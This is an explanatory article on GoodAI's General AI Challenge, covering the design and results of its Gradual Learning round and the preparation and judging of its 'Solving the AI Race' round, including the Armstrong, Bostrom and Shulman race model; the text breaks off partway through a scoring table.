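# GoodAI's General AI Challenge and its "Solving the AI Race" round

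## GoodAI, Marek Rosa and the $5 million prize fund

The General AI Challenge was a prize contest that GoodAI, a company in Prague, opened on 15 February 2017 with a promised fund of $5 million. GoodAI wanted to draw outside researchers, programmers and hobbyists into work on general artificial intelligence. It planned many rounds over several years and today lists two. For the first, Gradual Learning, which ran in 2017, GoodAI invited software agents that use old skills to pick up new ones. For the second, Solving the AI Race, which ran from January to May 2018, it invited written proposals on how to keep competition between AI developers from becoming dangerous.

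Narrow AI is the usual name for systems built for one task or a small group of related tasks. Such a system may beat people at its own task, but it cannot transfer its skill to a different one. In *General AI Challenge Round One*, their technical description of the contest, Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues (2017) classed almost all the AI of the time as narrow.

General AI, which GoodAI also calls AGI (artificial general intelligence), could learn and perform a broad range of intellectual tasks, as a person can. In *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence*, Rosa and Feyereisl (2016) required such a machine to handle as many tasks as most humans do, at least as accurately, a standard they admitted was vague. They called the division between narrow and general AI "somewhat contrived" because they thought it mainly marks how widely a technology applies.

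An AI race is a competition to build powerful AI first. Developers may neglect safety procedures or agreements with others to gain the advantage of being first. GoodAI's *Round results* also raises the concern that a few people will keep the benefits of the technology for themselves.

### A games studio pays for an AI company

Marek Rosa is a Slovak programmer and entrepreneur who founded the games studio Keen Software House in 2010. He had wanted to build human-level AI since childhood. In *The 5 Million Dollar General AI Challenge* (2017), he explained that he went into games first because a hit game could pay for AI research, while going from AI to games made no sense to him. The studio's hit, Space Engineers, came out in October 2013 and sold over a million copies in its first year, according to Keen Software House's *A Game Developer's Routine* (2015).

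In January 2014 Rosa started an AI team inside the studio. He made the project public in April 2015, in *Introducing our general artificial intelligence project with my personal $10M investment*, and would add more money if the team needed it. The team had 15 computer scientists and engineers. Its long-term goal was human-level intelligence, which was ten or more years away. Meanwhile, Rosa hoped to license the team's "AI brains" to makers of robots and software. Three months later Rosa (2015), in *Announcing GoodAI*, presented the team as a sister company of the studio, with himself as chief executive of both. So far it had produced only an agent that had learned to play Pong from screen pixels, another that could work through a maze game with several steps and a delayed reward, and a free design tool called Brain Simulator. By the time the contest opened, GoodAI had about 20 researchers.

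Rosa justified spending a games fortune this way by arguing that AI could improve itself. If engineers built a computer as mentally capable as a smart human, they could ask it to design a better version of itself, then ask that version to do the same, and so on. Rosa expected the gains to compound until the machine could take over invention from people, in medicine, space travel and everything else. In April 2015 he acknowledged that there were risks and said they should be dealt with carefully "when the time comes". By February 2017 he had listed more specific open problems, including how to keep a self-improving system on course and how to postpone or stop its self-improvement once it had begun.

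GoodAI's stated mission was to develop general AI "as fast as possible", to help humanity and understand the universe. This made the company a competitor in the race that the second round of its challenge was about. A countdown clock in the office stood at 3,482 days when Rosa wrote about it in February 2017, implying that general AI would arrive around the start of September 2026. Rosa described the clock as a way to keep the team focused. Asked for a real forecast, he said he did not know and that it could take 3 years or 30.

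### From one large prize to many rounds

Rosa and Feyereisl had proposed a contest in their framework of November 2016. They describe intelligence as a search for solutions in which each skill an agent acquires narrows the space it has to search. They apply the same idea to AI researchers, who cannot try every possible design for a general AI and so need shortcuts, such as a cash prize. They planned first to settle the requirements and test tasks for gradual learning, then to invite people to build an agent that passes. The winner would receive "millions of $" from GoodAI and possibly from other investors.

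The challenge GoodAI launched three months later spread the prize money much more thinly. Rosa (2017) wrote in *First round of General AI Challenge just launched* that the company had identified a set of open problems, each a milestone on the way to general AI. The rounds would address these problems one at a time, and GoodAI would distribute the $5 million among the participants over the following years. The opening "warm-up" round lasted six months and offered $50,000, or one per cent of the fund. The agent that did best in an objective test would win $15,000 and the best idea, as chosen by a jury, would win $10,000, with the remainder going to second and third places. In the post, Rosa did not specify how the other $4.95 million would be divided.

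Olga Afanasjeva, GoodAI's chief operating officer and the director of the Challenge, called the approach "citizen science" in an interview with the events company RE•WORK. Anyone could enter, alone or in a team, and use any method. Microsoft gave entrants free time on its Azure cloud service so that people without the hardware for large experiments could compete, and the chip company Nvidia contributed a graphics processor as an extra prize. Araya, a partner company in Japan, organised opening meetups in Tokyo and New York where people could find teammates. Winners of the warm-up round were free to publish their solutions under an open licence.

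Rosa gave three reasons for holding a public contest. GoodAI's own teams were already working on the same milestones, and he thought that "outsourcing" them to a larger community would bring results sooner. A contest would also bring a greater variety of approaches, since GoodAI had only three groups pursuing different designs for a general AI and could add many more this way at little cost. He also hoped to find future colleagues among the entrants. All three would benefit GoodAI's own search as well as the field, which helps to explain why a small company would promise prizes worth half of what its founder had put into it.

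He also planned for a round in which nobody passed the test. GoodAI would probably run the round again, perhaps with changed rules or tasks, and entrants could build on their first attempt. One reader of the blog pointed out that GoodAI might declare a round unsolved, restart it, and quietly keep a solution that worked. George Mamakos replied that GoodAI would have no exclusive right to any entry, that entrants could publish their work wherever they liked, and that the secret test tasks would be made public after the evaluation. Outsiders could then check a verdict for themselves, but his reply did not cover the prize for the best idea, which depended on the jury's opinion.

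In early 2017 the organisers mentioned further "technical and theoretical rounds". A later version of GoodAI's *General AI Challenge* page widened the subject to include the social and political problems that general AI might cause, and the AI race round falls into this category.

### The AI Roadmap Institute

GoodAI had arrived at its milestones by drawing up roadmaps, which are ordered lists of the skills a machine would need on the way to human-level intelligence and the research problems between one skill and the next. Other groups had their own plans, described in different terms, and in August 2016 Rosa (2016) suggested creating an independent institute solely to study roadmaps. GoodAI dates the institute's founding to 8 December 2016, at a workshop on machine intelligence during NIPS, a major machine learning conference, in Barcelona.

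The workshop paper by Rosa and Feyereisl, *Consolidating the Search for General AI*, proposed both the institute and the prize contest. The institute was to collect the roadmaps of different research groups, translate them into common terms and show where they agreed, where they differed and which stages nobody was working on. The contest would then fund work on one of the hardest stages. GoodAI's *AI Roadmap Institute* page divides the roadmaps into those about how to build general AI and those about how to keep humanity safe before and after it arrives. The institute's interest in the second kind led it to help design the AI race round.

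The workshop paper compares two training environments for AI agents. GoodAI's School for AI places the agent in a simple visual world. In CommAI-env, made by researchers at Facebook, the agent receives only messages from a teacher. Rosa and Feyereisl called the two complementary, but suspected that an environment made only of language would make it harder to judge how difficult a task is.

That is a fair point, but it came from the makers of one of the two environments, and the institute, which Rosa had called independent, is more accurately described as a GoodAI project with outside advisers. GoodAI lists Rosa as the institute's founder and Feyereisl, a senior GoodAI researcher, as its executive director. Most of the others it lists on the team are GoodAI staff. The outsiders, listed as "collaborators and advisors", included José Hernández-Orallo of the Polytechnic University of Valencia,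 who studies how to measure machine intelligence, and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, who works on AI safety and later sat on the jury of the second round.

### Reception of the launch

The news site Quartz covered the contest on its first day, largely as a Facebook story. A few weeks earlier, a group in Facebook's AI laboratory had released a short paper on how to test for progress towards general AI, and Quartz reported that the group had now "found a home for their framework" at GoodAI. According to Quartz, the Facebook researchers came up with the plan for the competition, and two of them, Tomas Mikolov and Marco Baroni, were overseeing its execution. Quartz was reserved about the goal of general AI, which it said existed for now in the minds of science fiction writers.

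The paper in question is by Baroni, Joulin and colleagues (2017), *CommAI*. They argued that most researchers stick to narrow applications because the field has no objective way to measure anything broader, and they set out four requirements for a test:

- The machine should receive instructions and feedback in simple natural language.
- It should face a continuous flow of new but related tasks, and the test should measure how little data it needs for each new one.
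- Explicit rewards should become rarer as it learns.
- It should exchange single bits with its surroundings, with no structure given in advance, so that it has to work out for itself how to read what it receives.

Quartz was right about the collaboration but gave Facebook too much credit for the competition. GoodAI took its test platform from the Facebook group and modelled its training tasks on theirs. The contest itself was GoodAI's idea. Rosa and Feyereisl had proposed it in November 2016, two months before the *CommAI* paper, in which Baroni and colleagues thank Rosa and two of his GoodAI colleagues for feedback. The Facebook group also influenced GoodAI. It had described its approach in a 2015 manuscript, which Rosa and Feyereisl cite as one of the more complete frameworks in the field.

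The choice of platform is a little surprising given GoodAI's earlier doubts about environments made of language alone. Rosa explained that people can see why one task builds on another in a simple text-like setting, whereas in a computer game it would be much harder to tell whether an agent was reusing an old skill. He planned to move to richer environments eventually.

Much of the other early publicity came from people with a stake in the contest. RE•WORK, which published the interview with Afanasjeva, was a partner of the Challenge, and Rosa himself wrote the piece on the Singularity Weblog. GoodAI also gathered endorsements, mostly from Czech and Slovak technology figures. Jan Romportl, chief data scientist at the telephone company O2 Czech Republic, supported the project on safety grounds, arguing that open research and honest scientific debate were the best way to make sure that a general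 AI would be a good one. Before the launch, a member of the AI company Numenta's forum wrote in the thread *GoodAI General AI Challenge* that the organisers still seemed to be working out their criteria, but thought the forum's community had a good chance of competing.

### How many people took part

GoodAI's *General AI Challenge* page now lists totals of 698 registrations, 56 countries and 72 submissions. Rosa (2017) reported in *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge* that the first round had 13 submissions and more than 500 registered people from 56 countries. GoodAI counted 59 submissions and 194 registrations from 41 countries for the second round. The submissions from the two rounds add up to 72, and subtracting 194 from 698 leaves 504 registrations for the first round, which is consistent with Rosa's figure.

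The figure of 56 countries is the same for the first round as for the whole contest, so either the second round brought in no new countries or GoodAI did not update the number. The total of 698 may count some people twice, if they signed up for both rounds. The round that asked for a learning agent received about one submission for every 39 registrations, while the round that asked for a written proposal received nearly one for every three.

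## The Gradual Learning round, its results and the contests planned after it

GoodAI opened with gradual learning because it expected the ability to make every later skill easier to acquire. Rosa (2017) argued at the launch that an agent applying what it knows to new problems should need less data and computing than one that starts from nothing each time. GoodAI therefore measured how quickly an agent learned tasks it had never seen, not how well it performed tasks it had already mastered.

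Feyereisl and colleagues asked for agents that use what they have learned, adapt quickly to unseen problems and avoid catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an earlier skill when a learning system trains on a new one. Entrants had six months to train an agent on public tasks. They then sent it to GoodAI, where it had to learn a secret curriculum, a sequence of increasingly difficult tasks.

### What the agent saw

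At each step the environment sends the agent one byte of data and a reward of -1, 0 or 1, and the agent answers with one byte. A byte has 256 possible values, enough for letters, digits and punctuation. The Facebook platform that GoodAI adapted had sent single bits. Feyereisl and colleagues accepted that bytes made the interface slightly less flexible, but they wanted messages that people could read and less complex tasks. José Hernández-Orallo pointed out on Rosa's blog that the agent's inputs and outputs now came from the same set of symbols, which is unusual in reinforcement learning (training by reward and punishment). An agent could start with a simple operation, such as copying its input, and then combine it with other operations.

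The agent gets no other information, so it doesn't know which task it is in or when one task ends and the next begins. It also cannot ask to go back and practise an earlier task. In many of the public tasks, the rule for giving rewards changes as the agent progresses.

The harder public tasks, called mini-tasks, came from Baroni and colleagues. The environment describes a set of strings, and the agent must recognise or produce one. For example, given the description "AB or CD" and the string "ABAB", the agent should answer "true", followed by a full stop. If it answers wrongly, the environment writes out the correct answer. Later descriptions use "and", which means that every listed piece must appear in the string. Descriptions with "not" come next, and finally the agent has to write a matching string itself. An agent that has learned to look for one piece or another should need less time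 to learn to look for both. Baroni and colleagues conjectured that the machine learning methods of the day could not solve these tasks without astronomical numbers of examples.

Feyereisl and colleagues agreed that the mini-tasks, though simple for an educated person, were extremely complex for an agent that started with no knowledge and rarely got a reward. They broke the mini-tasks down into simpler micro-tasks, each teaching one skill the agent would need later. In one of the easiest, the environment picks a character at random, and the agent has to discover which one and send it back.

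Frank Buss, a programmer who commented on Rosa's launch post, tried this task by hand and could not solve it, though the answer was obvious once he read the code. A GoodAI developer replied that some of the people who had tested the tasks also failed the early ones, but that somebody had solved every task. The later tasks were easier for people because they bring helpful assumptions. Buss thought that designing micro-tasks to teach a given mini-task might be harder than building the AI, and the developer conceded that the right curriculum was "half of the problem". Buss also predicted that nobody would write a program that solved all the tasks.

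### How an agent passed a task

Each task has many versions, called instances, which share the same rule but differ in details such as the required character. To pass an instance, the agent must collect a run of positive rewards with no negative one in between. In the code released for the General AI Challenge, the default is ten correct answers in a row, and one wrong answer resets the count to zero. After the agent has passed enough instances, the environment moves it to the next task.

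Every instance has two time limits. A solution counts only if the agent finishes before the soft limit. By default, the agent gets 50 questions to produce its run of ten, counted from when the environment has shown it enough to work out the answers. If it misses the soft limit, the instance continues for a while so that the agent can explore and perhaps learn something useful. At the hard limit, the environment ends the instance and starts a new one. Feyereisl and colleagues added these limits because a stuck agent could not request a different instance.

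The whole evaluation could take no more than 24 hours on hardware that GoodAI specified. The main prize would go to the agent that completed the curriculum in the fewest steps, so an agent that solved every task except the last would not qualify.

The tasks were simple enough that a programmer could have written the answers into an agent. Feyereisl and colleagues admitted this and relied on the secret curriculum to detect such agents, which should fail on tasks that differed from the public ones. They also warned that a single public curriculum might be too small a sample for an agent to learn from, in which case entrants might have to write more tasks themselves.

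A curriculum also needs a way to rank tasks by difficulty. The organisers borrowed one from computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies how natural processes store and use information. They proposed modelling each task as the smallest machine that predicts the environment's responses to the agent as accurately as possible. Each state of the machine groups together all the past exchanges that lead to the same predictions. The complexity of the task is the Shannon entropy of those states, or roughly how many bits of memory it takes to keep track of one's place in the task. A machine that spends equal time in each of eight states has a complexity of three bits. Feyereisl and colleagues drew these machines for a few of the micro-tasks but left the calculation of their complexity for later, so the designers ordered the public tasks by their own judgement.

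### Two conditions on step counts

Besides finishing the curriculum, an agent had to meet two conditions, both of which compare numbers of steps. Write N(T3) for the number of steps that an untrained agent needs to pass task T3, and N(T3 | T1, T2) for the number it needs if it has already learned T1 and T2. In this notation, the condition for gradual learning is:

N(T3 | T1, T2) < N(T3)

The condition for avoiding catastrophic forgetting is:

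N(T2 | T1, T2, T3) ≤ c × N(T2 | T1, T2)

Here c is a constant specific to the agent. After learning T3, the agent may need to relearn T2 slightly, but it must return to an acceptable solution quickly.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untrained agent takes 40,000 steps to pass T3, while a copy that has already learned T1 and T2 takes 15,000, so the agent meets the condition for gradual learning. Suppose also that the trained copy could pass T2 again in 2,000 steps before it learned T3. If c is 1.5, it may take up to 3,000 steps to pass T2 after learning T3. It has kept the skill well enough if it takes 2,600 steps, but not if it takes 9,000.

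Feyereisl and colleagues wrote that meeting the condition for gradual learning does not ensure that gradual learning has occurred. It shows only that the agent does better on a later task after solving earlier ones. They did not elaborate, but the inequality measures how many steps the agent saves, not why it saves them. The agent in the example might have learned from T1 and T2 only that a few letters usually earn a reward. It would then guess faster in T3 without reusing any rules from those tasks. They also gave no value for c in the condition on forgetting, and with a large enough c almost any agent would pass.

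### Prizes and results

GoodAI offered $50,000 in prizes. It set aside $30,000 for the agents that completed the secret curriculum in the fewest steps, with $15,000 for first place, $10,000 for second and $5,000 for third. The other $20,000 was for the best ideas, with prizes of $10,000, $7,000 and $3,000. Entrants in the ideas category were welcome to submit a working agent but did not have to.

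According to GoodAI's *Gradual learning*, the official account of the results, the round received 13 submissions, eight of which included agents. The company's staff ran these agents on their own modified and extended version of the public curriculum. They tested the agents both with and without a "scrambler", which they had added to encourage general solutions and which made the tasks significantly harder. GoodAI later considered using the scrambler in tests on people to remove "many of the human biases" from the tasks, which suggests that it disguised the familiar characters and words.

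No agent completed the curriculum. The best came close to solving 25% of the tasks, and GoodAI kept the $30,000.

All 13 submissions could still win a prize for ideas. Some of the staff first read the papers without looking at how the agents had performed, and GoodAI drew up a shortlist of six. The four highest-scoring papers turned out to come from entrants whose agents did better than the rest. The final jury consisted of Pavel Kordik of the Czech Technical University, Alison Lowndes of Nvidia, Tomas Mikolov of Facebook, Roman Yampolskiy and members of the GoodAI team. They saw the papers and the test results, including those from extra tests for gradual learning, and each gave points to the three submissions they thought best.

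The jury found the top four submissions too close to choose between. It also wanted more work on all four before it would accept that any was on track to a robust mechanism for gradual learning. It named no winner and split the $7,000 second prize among the four finalists, or $1,750 each if the shares were equal. GoodAI paid out 14% of the cash it had offered for the round.

- Dan Barry, a former NASA astronaut, ran a company that made smart robots. He said that work on a general AI from first principles had already given him results he could use in them.
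- Andrés del Campo Novales, a software engineer at Microsoft in Denmark, found out about the contest two months before the deadline and spent almost 150 hours of his spare time on it. He said that his entry "was not yet what I wanted it to be".
- Andreas Ipp, a physicist at TU Wien, usually simulated collisions between heavy ions. He received the most points from the jury and won the Nvidia graphics card.
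- Susumu Katayama of the University of Miyazaki had worked for fifteen years on software that writes programs from examples.

The finalists were a varied group, as Rosa had hoped, and only Katayama was an AI researcher by profession.

### How Katayama's agent worked and where it got stuck

In *MagicHaskeller-based Incrementally Learning Agent*, Katayama (2018) explained his design by starting from AIXI, an idealized general agent that no computer can run. AIXI considers every program that could have produced the observations and rewards it has received. It gives shorter programs more weight, uses the weighted programs to predict how much reward each possible action would bring, and takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

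To make something like this computable, he used MagicHaskeller, a system he had developed independently of AIXI. MagicHaskeller has a library of small functions, such as one that drops the first few characters of a string. It combines them into every program of the right type and tests whether each one fits the examples. This is fast for short programs, but the number of candidates grows very quickly as programs get longer. His agent therefore adds useful programs to the library as it finds them, so a solution that would have been too long to find from scratch becomes a short combination of programs it has already learned. Katayama called the functions in the original library "instincts" and the later additions "learned skills".

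For the contest, the agent split the byte stream into separate exchanges and searched for a function that turned each question into the right answer. It also stored the feedback each question had received. Katayama expected it to handle the string tasks up to Micro 12, but it got stuck at Micro 7.2.

The correct answer in Micro 7.2 was the question with everything before the first space removed. MagicHaskeller could easily have generated a program to do this, but the agent chose one that took the remembered feedback and dropped its first word. That program also gave correct answers, but only once the memory had filled up, and the environment switched to a new instance before then. Katayama blamed himself for penalising look-up tables too little, so that the search did not favour a program that computed the answer over one that retrieved it from memory. Correcting this meant changing MagicHaskeller,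 and he ran out of time.

He also regretted building too many specialised functions into the agent "under the name of 'instinct'", and wondered whether he would have needed them if the look-up tables had been penalised properly. The organisers had worried about hard-coded answers, but hand-picked functions are harder to object to, because every learning system starts with something built in and the rules did not specify how much was acceptable.

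### What the organisers would have changed

Like Katayama, other entrants wanted more time. GoodAI acknowledged that some early tasks had switched instances sooner than entrants would have liked, and planned to let them run longer. It also planned to restrict messages to printable characters, because allowing all 256 values had caused needless technical trouble. Some agents had spent their entire 24 hours on the first task, so in future only those that reached a certain task within a time limit might get the full day. The company was also considering a leaderboard with automatic scoring to keep entrants motivated.

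GoodAI decided to drop prizes for ideas and use only objective tests in future programming rounds, because the jury had found it harder than expected to judge technical proposals from limited information. The judging may have been better than this suggests, since the staff scored the papers without seeing the test results and the four they scored highest were by people whose agents had done well. But the shortlist did not help the jury choose among the four. The new rule could not apply to the next round, which asked for written proposals on the AI race.

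GoodAI published only the secret tasks that at least one agent had solved. It held back the rest for a second round on gradual learning, so outsiders could not see which tasks no agent had solved. Comments on Rosa's launch post had led a worried reader to expect full publication.

### The second round on gradual learning and the Animal-AI Olympics

In September 2017 Rosa promised to continue the gradual learning round in 2018, partly because the finalists were eager to improve their agents. GoodAI appears never to have held that continuation, since it now lists only the original round and the one on the AI race.

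The nearest thing to a sequel was the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest run by other people to test AI agents on problems that psychologists use to study animals. GoodAI announced a partnership with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, based at the University of Cambridge, in *Collaborating on the Animal-AI Olympics* (2019). Matthew Crosby, one of the organisers, told IEEE Spectrum that an animal in a new situation will often solve the problem, whereas an AI trained for one task "won't even try".

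GoodAI's role in the contest is unclear. IEEE Spectrum presented it as a joint project of the Leverhulme Centre and GoodAI, with $10,000 in prizes. A year later, GoodAI's *Animal-AI Olympics results* (2020) said the company was "proud to support" a contest organised by the Leverhulme Centre, Imperial College London and Cambridge. *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges only Leverhulme funding. GoodAI was probably a supporting partner rather than a designer, though Hernández-Orallo, an adviser to its AI Roadmap Institute, co-wrote the paper.

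The agents moved around a small three-dimensional arena, saw it as pixels and had to find food. Sixty teams trained agents over four months and submitted them to a private server, which reported how many hidden tests each agent had passed. The full set had 900 tests in 12 categories, from plain navigation to using objects as tools. The contest had the richer kind of environment that Rosa had wanted to reach eventually and the automatic scoring that GoodAI had considered after its own round.

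Denys Makoviichuk won with an agent trained by deep reinforcement learning, which combines learning from rewards with large neural networks. He repeatedly built new training arenas, studied how the agent behaved in them and adjusted its rewards. For example, he gave it a small bonus for moving upwards, which taught it to look for ramps.

The results resembled those of 2017. The best score was 88.4% in simple Y-shaped mazes, 25.6% in tests of whether an agent remembers that an object still exists when it goes out of sight, and 9.5% in tool use. In tests that involved gravity, the better entries averaged 30.6%, while a simple hand-written program that moved towards anything the colour of food scored 40.7%. Crosby and colleagues found that many agents did not recognise food in the upper half of their view, probably because they had trained mostly with food on the ground. The organisers then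 published all 900 tests and began to prepare new hidden ones.

However, the Animal-AI Olympics did not replace the round GoodAI had promised. An agent passed a test if it collected enough food in a single attempt. Nobody counted how many steps an agent needed to learn a new task, or checked whether it could still do the old ones afterwards.

ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize, 2026), a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, is closer to the 2017 round because it rewards learning on the fly and efficient exploration. ARC Prize also keeps some of the games hidden so that agents cannot memorise them, much as GoodAI did with its secret curriculum.

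### GoodAI's later work

GoodAI moved on to other projects. By early 2021 its researchers were working with a robotics institute at Sorbonne University on controlling robotic legs for use in space, as part of the VeriDream project. They used quality diversity algorithms, which search for many different good solutions to a problem instead of a single best one. GoodAI lists only two collaborations, the Animal-AI Olympics and a programme of research grants.

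In the current biography on his blog, Rosa says he is focused on the games Space Engineers 2 and AI People, the engine that runs Space Engineers 2, and autonomous agents that control game characters or swarms of drones. He still describes GoodAI as a company he founded to develop general AI.

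## How the Solving the AI Race round was prepared, run and judged

GoodAI prepared its second round at two workshops in 2017, one in Prague and one in Tokyo. Six people attended the Prague workshop at the company's head office on 29 May, four of them from GoodAI. One of the other two was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to human survival.

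In *Avoiding the Precipice* (2017), Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues reported on the meeting. They argued that being first to general AI would be decisive, because they expected the first system's abilities to grow exponentially and rivals to struggle to catch up. With so much at stake, developers may stop giving priority to "lengthy and tedious" safety work, making a disaster more likely. The group concentrated on the years before anyone has a general AI because it wanted to prevent a race rather than respond to one.

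### Roadmaps, timescales and a safety helpline

The report contains two example roadmaps. One is a timeline of the period before general AI, showing the actors, actions and risk factors that most influence each stage. The other, which GoodAI drew before the workshop, is a branching diagram that begins when a hypothetical company, C1, develops the first general AI. Each point is a state of the world, each link is a decision by C1, a government, a rogue actor or someone else, and traffic-light colours show how good or bad the outcomes are. When the group worked through such decisions, it often found that cooperation would spread safety measures and make the race less severe.

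Workshop participants had difficulty deciding how far ahead to plan. A roadmap for the next few years differs greatly from one for the long term, yet the two depend on each other. Afanasjeva and colleagues suggested working with probabilities instead of choosing one horizon. They asked, for example, what a roadmap should look like if there were a 25% chance of general AI within 15 years and a 75% chance of it taking between 15 and 400 years.

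Developers also disagree about when general AI will arrive, and wrong forecasts can do damage. If some developers keep announcing that it is near, others may stop believing them and underestimate the danger when a rogue developer really is about to deploy an unsafe system.

The group proposed that companies start cooperating in areas where they have little to lose commercially, such as developing talent or putting safety researchers in touch with industry. Interpretability (understanding how an AI reaches its outputs) and avoiding bias are suitable subjects because they already matter for narrow AI, so companies can work on them together without agreeing on when general AI will arrive. New members could join an alliance gradually, beginning with these low-stakes issues.

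The most specific proposal was an "AI safety helpline". It would let anyone draw on safety research for free without disclosing who they were or what they were building, so a company that feared losing its lead could still ask for help.

### The model behind the first-mover argument

Afanasjeva and colleagues cited *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) for the link between racing and disaster. The paper presents a mathematical model in which n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

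Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has now made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. Gain and cost balance when:

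s = µ / (en)

No team can then do better by changing its safety level alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. It rises with the number of teams (n) and the enmity between them (e), and falls as capability matters more relative to cutting corners (µ).

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. With µ set to 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

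| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In these examples, halving the enmity between two teams lowers the risk more than going from five teams to two, except when each team knows only its own capability. Surprisingly, the risk is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team can see how close the runner-up is, and in a tight race it cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

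This is awkward for GoodAI, which wanted more transparency. Armstrong and colleagues accepted that trust can reduce enmity and that secrecy can hinder trust. A company could perhaps be open about its goals and safety methods while keeping its progress secret. The anonymous helpline would fit the model well, since it would spread safety knowledge without revealing to competitors who is ahead. Afanasjeva and colleagues, citing the model, warned that some forms of cooperation might seem intuitive but make AI less safe.

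### What changed in Tokyo

GoodAI held the second workshop on 13 October 2017 at the Tokyo office of Araya, its partner in the Challenge. The 14 participants included Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute, Ó hÉigeartaigh again, and Danit Gal of Peking University, who later became a judge.

The working title was still "AI Race Avoidance", but the participants questioned whether avoidance was the right aim. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, who wrote up the discussion, said that competition is natural, helps people focus and brings out the best solutions. They concluded that it was perhaps better to "manage or guide" a race than to avoid it, and promised a new title.

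The participants were also less certain than the Prague group that the winner would take everything. They considered a race in which several developers advance side by side, as the United States and the Soviet Union did early in the space race. They also considered a general AI assembled from many narrow ones, with different owners controlling different parts. They worked on the assumption that developers in 2017 were competing over talent and narrow AI, and that a recognised winner-takes-all race might begin in about 15 years. They hoped for a future in which it would "be okay to come second".

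The Prague report had been mainly about neglected safety, but Rosa and colleagues gave equal weight to the danger that a select few would keep the benefits of the technology. They suggested that developers plan as if they did not expect to build the first transformative AI, or to be involved at all, which would give them a reason to favour rules that are good for everybody.

The launch date moved several times. In *AI Race Avoidance*, Rosa (2017) announced the round for November 2017 and then postponed it to February 2018 because GoodAI had found new partners and needed more time to finish the specifications. The final launch date was 18 January 2018.

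### The objection that GoodAI was racing too

GoodAI was an odd host for these discussions because it was helping to create the problem it was encouraging others to solve. Rosa wanted to build general AI "as fast as possible".

Rosa and colleagues did not answer this objection directly, but their report offers a partial reply. They wrote that a race can develop whatever the motives of those involved, and their first example was an organisation trying to build transformative AI as fast as possible to help humanity. This is almost word for word GoodAI's own mission. They recommended being as transparent as possible "in our own roadmaps and motivations". Rosa had also argued, in AI Business' *Marek Rosa and GoodAI*, that companies working on general AI had an opportunity to cooperate because there were so few of them.

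While the round was open, he told Chklovski (2018), in *The General AI Challenge*, that general AI was perhaps riskier to work on than other problems, but that it could make it possible to solve them all. In the same interview, he worried that a race might become so heated that "we kill each other" before anyone has the AI.

The reply is candid about motives, but its proposals would have required little sacrifice from GoodAI. Rosa and colleagues proposed studying the race, building trust and discussing how to govern AI development. They did not include slowing down among the things to do today, or say when GoodAI would be willing to slow down. They also warned that fearmongering could lead to too much regulation, a view that has good arguments behind it but is also convenient for a company that builds AI.

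### The call for proposals

The round opened on 18 January 2018 as "Solving the AI Race", with $15,000 in prizes and a deadline of 18 May. Rosa (2018), in *Launch of “Solving the AI Race” round of the General AI Challenge*, asked the public how to deal with the two dangers discussed in Tokyo: the neglect of safety or agreements, and the hoarding of benefits by a few. He invited people from every discipline because a transformative AI would probably affect every part of society. A 17-member advisory board, with members from Facebook, Microsoft, Tencent and several universities, had helped design the round. Board member Roman Yampolskiy told Danaylov (2018), in *GoodAI launches “Solving the AI Race” round of the General AI Challenge*, that researchers in a race trade "getting it done right" for "getting it done right now".

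According to GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race*, entrants could propose a policy for immediate use, answer a particular question about the race, offer a framework or roadmap for understanding it, or suggest a better way to approach the whole problem. GoodAI gave economic analyses, models of race dynamics and plans for doctoral research as examples. Each entry needed a summary in English of no more than two pages, and could include a longer document with no page limit. By entering, authors allowed GoodAI to publish their work.

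The short summary made it easy for newcomers to take part, and the round attracted 59 entries. The summary also meant the judges had to compare very different kinds of work, such as policies and frameworks for analysis, which can't fail in practice the way policies can.

### From two juries to one panel

Afanasjeva and colleagues originally planned two stages of judging. A jury of experts would award one prize to the idea, preferably an actionable strategy, that showed the most promise for safe development. Industry leaders would then consider the experts' ten best entries, and any others they wanted, and award a "business acceptance" prize. They could pick out a proposal with the potential for a breakthrough even if it did not yet look feasible. The plan would have tested whether the companies that had to carry out a proposal would accept it.

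GoodAI used a simpler procedure. As Rosa (2018) explained in *Solving the AI Race finalists*, the company's staff read all 59 entries and drew up an anonymised shortlist. The judges scored the shortlisted entries independently, so as not to influence one another, and then met to count the scores. GoodAI's *$15,000 of prizes for Solving the AI Race finalists* names the five judges:

- Danit Gal, by then at Keio University's Cyber Civilizations Research Center
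- Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville
- Virginia Dignum of TU Delft
- Marek Rosa of GoodAI
- Rodolfo Rosini, a partner at Zeroth.ai, which invests in AI start-ups

Rosa and Rosini were the only judges from business, and neither represented one of the large companies whose cooperation many proposals would need. GoodAI also had a good deal of control over the result, because its staff chose the shortlist and its chief executive was on the panel. Removing names from the entries protected entrants from favouritism, but GoodAI, which was developing general AI itself, could still have favoured proposals that suited developers.

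### The five criteria and a weakness in the scoring

The judges gave each entry between 0 and 3 points on each of five criteria. The table shows what each criterion assessed, with invented scores for two imaginary entries. One proposes an annual festival where AI companies celebrate their safety work, and the other a binding treaty with inspections of AI laboratories.

| Criterion | What the judges assessed | Festival | Treaty |
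|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Potential to improve the chances of a good future for humanity | 0 | 3 |
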